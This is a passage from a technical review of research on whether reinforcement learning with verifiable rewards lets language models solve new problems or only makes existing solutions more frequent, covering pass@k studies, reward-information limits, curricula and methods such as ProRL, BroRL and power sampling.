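| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 (maths), 1,024 (other) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 256 (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model, but not always by a convincing margin. A question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts will show no success in about 37% of runs of 8,192 attempts, so some questions would change category even if training had no effect. A split at least as uneven as Phi4-Reason-Plus's 16 gains and 23 losses would arise by chance about one time in three. One as uneven as Skywork's 26 gains and 86 losses would almost never arise by chance, although 31 of Skywork's 34 losses in mathematics came from a single set of Olympiad questions.

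Most of the starting models had also been trained on worked reasoning. Skywork's starting model, for instance, was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The counts measure what further RLVR added to such models, which may be less than it would add to a model that had only been pretrained.

A model of 1.5 billion parameters lost more Olympiad questions as DAPO training continued. After 30 steps, it had gained 13 and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. In another comparison, Wu and colleagues tested two models trained from the same starting point. The one trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example solutions, gained 49 Olympiad questions and lost 25, while the one trained with DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. This fits the idea that examples from outside the model can supply approaches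 that its own rollouts seldom contain.

The losses also show that the ideal optimum describes actual training poorly. At that optimum, the success rate on every question is at least as high as before, so pass@k cannot fall for any *k*. Real training works from limited samples. When a rollout succeeds, its tokens gain probability at the expense of everything else, including correct solutions that were not sampled. Because questions share the same weights, an improvement on one can also harm another. If real training can lose solutions that the formula would preserve, then the fact that the formula does not predict new abilities is weak evidence that training cannot produce them.

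The measured gain also depends on how many attempts the models are allowed. On one set of dice puzzles, a starting model solved none in four attempts, 48% in 1,024 and all of them in 8,192. After unusually long reinforcement learning, it solved 82% in four attempts and all of them in 32. Training therefore appears to add about half the puzzles if the limit is 1,024 attempts and none if it is 8,192, although the trained model needs hundreds of times fewer attempts to solve them all.

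### How easier problems can open up harder ones

The theorem for effective support fails most clearly when a hard problem consists of steps that also occur in easier ones. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.1^{10}=10^{-10},$$

or once in ten billion attempts, so training on this problem alone would practically never produce a success. One-step problems are much easier to learn from, because about 81% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain a correct answer. If training on them raises each step's success rate to 90%, and the skill carries over, the probability for the ten-step problem becomes

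$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

The model now succeeds in about 35% of its attempts at a problem that it had never solved in training. This counts as expansion under the pass@k test, since the base model would have failed at any practical number of attempts. But the solution is a new combination of steps that the base model could already do, so this kind of expansion does not require a new concept.

In real training, the model also has to learn how to combine the steps, which this arithmetic doesn't cover. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, can learn this from final-answer rewards. The task gives a state and a list of transformations and asks for the state after all of them, much like following a deck of cards through a series of known shuffles.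 The network can already carry out any single transformation, but it has to learn which one to apply next.

Reinforcement learning succeeded on short lists. On much longer lists, the untrained network did no better than chance, and most of its rewards came from lucky guesses that carried no useful information about the right order, so the updates were exponentially small. When Huang and colleagues mixed lists of different lengths, the outcome depended on how far apart the lengths were. If they were close, progress on one length began to help with the next before the network had fully mastered the first. If they were far apart, the success rate on the longer lists stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly.

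During such a plateau, training on the shorter lists was still improving the network's choice of transformation, even after its score on them had stopped rising noticeably. A long period without success on a hard problem therefore doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. However, *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that raising the difficulty in stages helped only up to a point and then reduced performance.

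Like Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, Huang and colleagues leave out part of the problem. Their network can already do every step when training starts, so they show how a model can learn to chain known steps but not how it might acquire an unknown one. Suppose that nine of the ten steps above each succeed 90% of the time, but the tenth depends on an idea that the model produces once in 10¹² attempts. The chance of a full solution is then about 4×10⁻¹³, and more practice on the other nine steps can raise it to 10⁻¹² at most.

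A curriculum could still help if the model could earn rewards on easier problems for finding parts of the missing idea. Zero developed in stages like this. People used a mark for an empty column long before they treated zero as a number, and the mark was useful by itself. We don't know whether most important concepts have such intermediate stages, and the answer matters more for RLVR than the support theorem does. Unlike self-play, a fixed collection of mathematics problems may have gaps exactly where a new idea is needed.

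### One bit per rollout

Another argument for a strict limit concerns the amount of information in the reward. If a rollout succeeds with probability *p*, its pass/fail result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. As *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows, the maximum is one bit, at a success rate of 50%. The figure falls to 0.54 bits at one success in eight. At 1 in 10,000 it is about 0.0015 bits, so the model would need nearly 700 rollouts to receive one bit. *STRIDE* (2026) applies the same limit to reasoning: a pass/fail reward can convey at most one bit about what the correct steps were. Two solutions with completely different mistakes both receive a zero.

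Pretraining provides far more information than reinforcement learning, because the model learns from every token in the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 could store about three bits per token of training text. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base would correspond to about 44 trillion bits. The pass/fail results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits. As *bits per sample* points out, reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation per sample, because a model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one result.

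These figures show that RLVR cannot teach a model large numbers of arbitrary facts. A model that doesn't know a thousand telephone numbers will not learn them efficiently from being told only that its answers are wrong. Some people go further and infer that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour that the base model already has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out this reasoning and asks why the method nevertheless works so well.

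A useful concept, however, can be very short. The definition of a group, a central idea of modern algebra, fits into a few hundred characters, and a few million bits could specify many definitions of that length. Singling out an output with a probability of one in 10¹² takes only about 40 bits, or 40 pass/fail results if each one rules out half of the remaining possibilities. But RLVR samples complete attempts, which aren't chosen to halve the possibilities. When practically all of them fail, each failure carries almost no information, far below the one-bit limit, and the problem is again to find a first success.

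The limit also applies only to information that enters from outside, and a system can learn a great deal by working out the consequences of what it already has. The result of a chess game (win, draw or loss) carries at most 1.6 bits. AlphaZero received only such results and the rules, yet it learned many human chess concepts and some plans that were unfamiliar to grandmasters. All of this follows from the rules of chess, but finding it takes computation. AlphaZero's search did much of that computation, whereas in RLVR the model has to do the equivalent work within its rollouts.

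## Comparing trained models with their base models by repeated sampling

A base model should catch up with its trained version when both get enough attempts if RLVR mostly makes existing answers more frequent, but not if RLVR lets the model solve new problems. Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and much of the later work disputes or tries to explain their findings.

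### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models known for high scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. In programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions or write out long reasoning, so those comparisons show what RLVR adds to a partly trained model.

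Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. Yue and colleagues drew 128 attempts per problem on the easier mathematics sets and 1,024 on the AIME, and used the unbiased estimator from the Codex paper to calculate pass@k for smaller k. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, the estimator gives

$$1-\binom{1023}{k}\Big/\binom{1024}{k}=\frac{k}{1024}.$$

A problem solved in only one of 1,024 attempts has a pass@k of 12.5% at k = 128 and 100% at k = 1,024, so at the largest k one correct attempt counts as much as a thousand. The base models took the lead towards that end of the curve.

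The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. On the AIME, Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by nearly 30 points with one attempt, but the base models still overtook them with more attempts. The results for programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

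### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

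To find out whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, they measured perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a response of *T* tokens to problem *x*,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses each from the base model and the trained model on two AIME problems. The trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own responses. They concluded that all the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

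Two problems are very little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and perplexity is an average, so it can hide a step the base model would almost never take. Take a response of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2. If the probability of one token falls from 80% to one in a million, the perplexity rises only to about 1.22, but the base model becomes 800,000 times less likely to write the response. A crucial new idea could take up only a few tokens. Correct solutions from the base model are better evidence, because they show directly that it could solve the problem.

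Even those solutions don't show which concepts the models used. Two models can get the same pass@k score by solving the same problems with different methods. A trained model can also solve an additional problem by chaining familiar steps more reliably. Competition problems have known solutions in established mathematics, so they seldom require new concepts. The comparison is good evidence that large gains on such problems don't need new concepts, but it can't show what a model would need to surpass every human mathematician.

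### Six algorithms and a stronger teacher

The result might have depended on the training algorithm, so Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms. One was GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The other five calculate or apply the updates differently. All six runs used 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

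| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |

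All six algorithms more than doubled the base model's pass@1 and left its pass@256 nearly unchanged. At k = 256, three of the trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six were slightly ahead on MATH500, so the table doesn't support the stronger claim that base models always outperform trained ones with enough attempts.

Longer training reduced the number of problems the model could solve within many attempts. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. This was partly because the trained model's answers had become less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature until a trained model's output was as varied as its base model's, which helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. Training with 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 also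 helped slightly, whereas adding a KL penalty lowered pass@128 substantially.

These training runs were small. With 128 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, 450 steps produce 460,800 rollouts, less than a tenth of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The largest model compared had 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result.

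Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested, so the test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. But approaches that are new to a small model may not be new to people. DeepSeek-R1 was pretrained on human text and then trained with reinforcement learning, and the result doesn't show which stage supplied the approaches the smaller model learned.

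### Counting only sound reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random therefore solves any given problem within 1,024 attempts with probability

$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx 0.64.$$

It would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average, as many as the trained model in the AIME comparison above. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that gives many different wrong answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance than a model that repeats the same wrong answer. Since RLVR makes answers less varied, some of the problems that the trained model appears to lose the ability to solve may be ones that the base model got right only by guessing.

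Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. They used the same estimator as before, but *c* now excludes correct answers with flawed reasoning. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had a model with 8 billion parameters judge each one several times. They then calculated the score under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

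On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH500 and a set of easier competition problems, because the base model also found sound solutions quickly. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

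Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and 20% of attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. After GRPO's normalisation, sound attempts score +1.46 on average and flawed ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning, though only indirectly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

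Lucky guesses can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' result. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's successful solutions to its hardest AIME problems and found sound reasoning for five of six, leaving out a seventh that was too unclear to judge. Wen and colleagues' evidence, which comes from a single pair of models and an imperfect judge, suggests that RLVR can lead a model to sound solutions that its base model doesn't find in 1,024 attempts, although the base model might find them in 10,000.

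### Gains hidden by larger losses

A total can also hide the fact that a model has learned to solve some problems while forgetting how to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model went through about 7,500 problems 20 times, with 8 rollouts per problem each time.

Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that once one rollout in eight succeeds on a problem, pass@256 is already close to 100%, so more practice on that problem can't noticeably raise it. But more practice can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. They call this overtraining with respect to pass@256. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%,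 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

On three test sets totaling 976 problems, the base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems. After the second pass, the model in training solved 70 of these at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Yuan and colleagues also counted the final model's correct attempts on each gained problem and the base model's correct attempts on each lost problem.

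| Correct attempts out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

As with Wu and colleagues' counts, chance alone would produce some of these changes. If a model's success rate stays the same and it succeeds once in two sets of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either set. With *c* successes in total, the chance that all of them fall in the later set is

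$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c},$$

which is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Most of the 38 gains are therefore weak evidence on their own. One of the gained problems had at least ten correct attempts, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand such cases. The losses are much harder to attribute to chance, since they outnumber the gains four to one overall and ten to one in the bottom row.

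Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems for which all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder test sets they report. GRPO normally produces no update when every rollout fails, but here each failure received a reward of −1, which made the failed attempts less likely and left more probability for other approaches. The base model could probably already solve many of the selected problems given more attempts. If it solves a problem on 5% of attempts, it has about a 66% chance of failing all eight rollouts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

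They turned this into a training method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. With this method, pass@256 was 96.6% on MATH500, against 96.2% for the base model, and 81.1% on Minerva, against 80.9%. On OlympiadBench, the two were equal at 78.5%. The only large gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three problems out of 30. The method mostly prevented losses, and these figures show little sign of a large set of newly solvable problems.

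### Why rare solutions disappear

An update on one problem changes weights that the model also uses for others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express the effect on another problem $x'$ and solution $y'$ as

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx \eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

Here η is the step size and *A* is the score of the attempt the model just learned from. The dot product measures how much the two solutions move the weights in the same direction. When it is negative, learning from a successful attempt with a positive score makes the other solution less likely. During training, the models became less likely to write correct solutions that the base model had produced.

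The Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so RLVR gradually shifted the model towards it. Code had worked better on Minerva, and the model stopped solving some of the problems there that it had previously solved with code. Pass@1 for the 7-billion-parameter model still rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems for which the model's most probable answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's outputs, pass@256 rose to 71.7%. The model does not need a new concept to favour one known method over another or to keep both.

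Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the effect of training depends on whether the model's most common answer is already correct. If it is, concentrating probability on that answer helps. But doing so can remove correct solutions that are rare, because training seldom samples them and so seldom reinforces them, and updates from other problems can make them even rarer.

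Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate. The group most at risk had rates between roughly 0.2% and 10%, so one attempt would usually fail but 256 attempts had a reasonable chance of producing a success. After GRPO, pass@256 in this group fell by 39 points, and Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems. Losses fell to 91 with an added penalty that kept the model close to its base on problems with no observed success. Both methods gained almost nothing on problems beyond the base model's reach.

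The 654 losses for this one group exceed the average of 201 that an appendix gives for all problems together, so the two figures can't be counts from the same set. Scores from Zhou's first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' GRPO results to the decimal at both pass@1 and pass@256 on two test sets, although Zhou describes a longer run with larger batches. Independent training runs would rarely agree so closely. Zhou's mechanism is plausible and fits the other studies, but his results are poor evidence of independent confirmation.

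### Familiar problems and unfamiliar ones

If a model learns to solve some problems during training and loses the ability to solve others, the net change should depend on how many problems the base model could already solve. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* to explain why studies of RLVR disagree. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first, even when a new task requires something else.

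The first test used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because the researchers could control all its training data. They pretrained the network on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then applied GRPO with a reward for naming the digit correctly. Training on a balanced mixture or mainly on common digits reduced pass@k. Training mainly on rare digits raised it at first, but the network then began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such decline.

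They found a similar trade-off when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. Its pass@128 on OlympiadBench fell from 68.8% to 66.4% after 512 steps on easy problems, but rose to 69.9% after 512 steps on hard problems instead. With up to 2,048 steps on hard problems, pass@128 over the whole test set declined, but the model kept improving on problems that the base model had never solved. Chance alone would produce some apparent gains on such problems, but a model trained on the full mixture had the same chance of lucky successes and gained less, so the choice of training problems probably mattered. The hard training set excluded any problem that an earlier trained model couldn't solve, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on problems with no known way to get a first success.

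According to this account, pretraining prepares a model well for mathematics, so it has many solutions to lose there, and those losses can hide its gains. It has little to lose on an unfamiliar type of puzzle, so gains dominate the total. This could explain why Yue and colleagues found shrinkage in mathematics while ProRL, which used unusually long training, found expansion on some reasoning tasks. This explanation is still an interpretation, because the experiments used only digits and mathematics.

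*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* also contains some direct evidence about representations. Its experiments approximated each trained model by adding the first-order effect of the weight changes to the base model, which keeps the base model's features fixed. The approximation was close for four RLVR-trained models, with a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13 from the real model, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate worked solutions. RLVR therefore seems to have improved results in the four RLVR-trained models mainly by making different use of features that the base model already had. This overall measure could still miss a small new feature, and much longer training might change the features more.

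### Better answers without reinforcement learning

If RLVR only concentrates probability on answers that a base model already favours, a better way of sampling should have a similar effect without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from a power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power α:

$$p_\alpha(y)\propto p(y)^\alpha.$$

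Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it adjusts one token at a time. Suppose that opening A has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation, while opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to two equally likely continuations. The complete responses then have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With α = 4, power sampling selects A about 61% of the time, because it favours openings that lead to a probable complete response. Sampling at the corresponding low temperature selects B about 84% of the time, because B is the more probable first step.

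Nobody can calculate this distribution directly, because it would require adding up the probabilities of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it in steps:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random earlier position, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions by their probability under the base model, corrects for how likely the model was to propose each, and keeps or rejects the new one at random according to the result.
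4. After several rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

The procedure uses no reward and never checks an answer, but it requires far more computation. With 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, the model generates roughly 43 times as many tokens as it keeps. Karan and Du report that the procedure nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, beat it on the 164 programming problems from the Codex paper, and produced more varied answers.

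Later versions of the sampler are faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain about the next token. This method reached 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to the 77.5% that Yuan and colleagues got by training the same model with GRPO in a different setup. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many candidates in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler. Its pass@k also keeps rising with more samples, whereas the curves for RLVR-trained models level off. These methods leave the base model's weights unchanged, so gains of this size on these problems can't depend on concepts formed during reinforcement learning.

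The method does less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the original sampler on three base models. On MATH500 it added 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the RLVR-trained models remained about 10 points ahead. On AIME problems it gave no consistent gain, perhaps partly because the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22% with the sampler.

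Zhang and colleagues then tested which token choices accounted for the improvement. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write each response, but inserted the RLVR-trained version's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, alone raised the score to 13.2%. That is about a third of the gain, from a word with no mathematical content. The word presumably set off a more careful style of reasoning that the base model already had.

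The later insertions contributed more, and the base model's top-ranked tokens worked much less well at the same positions. Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't rule out that some of the insertions supplied an idea, because the mixed responses averaged about 6,200 tokens and the inserted 4% is roughly 250 tokens, enough to state a mathematical definition. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so mixing can give most of the benefit of training without all of the loss in variety.

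## Longer training and curricula

Yue and colleagues' own training runs lasted at most 450 steps, so the limits they found might have come from how people trained models in early 2025. Researchers have since tried much longer runs, more varied tasks, more rollouts per problem, and hints for hard problems. Some of these changes let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, often with help from easier problems or from a stronger model that can already solve the harder ones.

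### How ProRL was able to train for longer

In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers published ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a training recipe. They argued that RLVR seems limited mainly in domains where base models are already well trained, and that it can considerably expand a model's abilities in other domains. NVIDIA's follow-up report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes the training in detail.

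The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. NVIDIA trained it on about 136,000 problems whose answers a program could check. They included 96 types of logic puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators. On programming problems, the reward was the share of test cases that the model's code passed, so partly working code still received some reward.

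Long runs tend to stall because the model settles on a narrow range of outputs too early. The rollouts in a group then become too similar to learn from. To delay this, NVIDIA sampled at a high temperature and loosened the clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The usual limit is 20% in either direction. NVIDIA raised the upper limit to 40%, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to about 1.4% in one update instead of 1.2%. The higher limit helps rare tokens that lead to correct answers become common.

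A small KL penalty also kept the model close to a reference copy. As the model moved away from this copy, the penalty came to dominate the updates and progress slowed. NVIDIA therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's record of past updates. After each reset, the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its starting point.

Training took eight successive runs, about 16,000 GPU-hours and a good deal of human intervention. For instance, when NVIDIA extended the first run, scores on programming problems suddenly fell, and a reset restored progress. In later runs, NVIDIA added instruction-following tasks, penalised responses that never ended, and temporarily doubled the rollouts per problem from 16 to 32. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a second version of the model was trained for 3,000 steps.

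| Domain | Training problems | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 14.7 |
| Programming | 24,000 | 13.9 |
| Science | 25,000 | 25.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | 54.8 |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | 18.1 |

The gain was largest on the puzzles, where the starting model was weakest. It had already learned a lot of mathematics from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but it did badly even on puzzles that needed only simple algebra or arithmetic. This was partly because the checker rejected answers in the wrong format. The instructions asked for answers between special tags, but the model kept putting them in a box, as is customary in mathematics. NVIDIA found that the model learned the right format easily and then scored well on these puzzles. Some of the 54.8-point gain therefore came from learning the answer format.

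A low starting score did not guarantee a large gain. On the harder puzzle categories, including games and abstract pattern puzzles, the model often made no meaningful progress. NVIDIA attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests that the model may need more example solutions before reinforcement learning can help.

### What the starting model could do with more attempts

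Wu and colleagues, including several of ProRL's developers, later gave the starting model and the trained model thousands of attempts at the same puzzles. They also clarified the prompts and accepted answers in other formats, so the starting model lost fewer points for presentation.

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts allowed | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
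|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a 20-node graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Moving boxes (boxnet) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Number patterns (arc_1d) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Power functions | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

In the graph puzzle, the model must colour every node so that no two connected nodes share a colour. The starting model solved 41% of these puzzles in 1,024 attempts and 90% in 4,096, much as it had eventually caught up with the trained model on the dice puzzles. With only one or two attempts, it solved none and the trained model solved nearly all, so a comparison limited to so few attempts would look like a clear case of expansion.

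On the graph puzzle, the starting model's score jumps from 41% to 76% between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, a larger rise than doubling the attempts should produce. If a puzzle remains unsolved after the first 1,024 attempts with probability *x*, the chance that it is solved only in the next 1,024 is *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 25%. The 35-point rise must therefore be partly due to chance or a change in the procedure, and the starting model may not have caught up quite as quickly as the figures suggest.

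ProRL outscored its starting model on boxnet and arc_1d at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. On boxnet, the starting model needed 16,384 attempts to match ProRL's score with 512. The results on these two puzzles are better evidence of expansion than those on the graph puzzle, though both models' boxnet scores were still rising when the test ended.

In the last three rows, the starting model overtook ProRL. Some of that may be luck, since the number of legs in a list of animals is easy to guess in 1,024 attempts. Across the main comparison's benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model had failed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. In mathematics alone, the counts were 9 and 62.

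Even the 48 gains don't show that the starting model had no chance of solving those questions. If a model fails *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$u_n=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

A model that has failed a problem 8,192 times could still have a success rate of about one in 2,700. At that rate, a training run with as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would be expected to produce nearly 2,000 successes. After 256 failures, the rate could be as high as 1.2%. A model may therefore have produced correct answers during training to a problem it never solved in a test.

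### More rollouts per problem

When Liu and colleagues trained the 3,000-step ProRL model for another 535 steps with the same recipe, its average math and puzzle scores hardly changed. Their alternative, BroRL, samples 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, this raises the chance of sampling at least one success from 1.6% to 40%.

Larger groups should also reduce forgetting. Liu and colleagues analysed a single update to the probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens. Updates to the sampled tokens always increase the total probability of correct ones, but side effects on tokens missing from the sample can reduce it. The expected size of the term behind these side effects, for a token with probability *p* and a group of *N* samples, is

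$$p^2(1-p)^N.$$

For a token with a probability of 1%, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 512 reduces this term by more than 99%. In a simulation, very large groups prevented any correct token from losing probability. However, about 8% of the simulated tokens were correct from the start, so the simulation shows how to keep good answers but not how to find an extremely rare one.

BroRL's practical gains were small. It used about 20 million further rollouts, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training. Scores rose from 61.7% to 63.0% in mathematics, from 52.0% to 54.2% in programming and from 61.3% to 63.1% on the puzzles. With equal computing time, BroRL beat continued ProRL by a third of a percentage point. These are single-attempt scores, so sharpening could explain all the gains. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) found no improvement in test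 pass@1 when rollouts per problem rose from one to four, although training needed fewer rounds.

### When every attempt fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report the clearest negative result in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of the connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model had to write the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. A model that chose a branch at random and followed it without errors would succeed about one time in ten. This model never succeeded during training, so it evidently couldn't follow a branch reliably either.

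Prakash and Buvanesh tried a standard variant of GRPO and three methods meant to cope better with rare rewards. Two of the three reward individual steps by checking whether a step makes success more likely, and the other trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right. All four methods scored zero. The step rewards did not help because the attempts that continued from each step failed too. Prakash and Buvanesh then judged the steps with stronger models, which could solve the task 65% or 85% of the time. This gave the model being trained rewards to learn from, but its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

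When the only change was that half of the training networks had five branches of five nodes, the same GRPO variant learned to solve the large networks as well. One of the stronger models, trained only on the small networks, could already solve about 65% of the large ones.

Training on easier networks helped only when they required the same kind of search as the large ones. When the easier networks had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. Neither habit helped with the large networks, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that progress stalls if the gap in difficulty is too wide. Training on a mixture of all the sizes also worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which easier problems will help.

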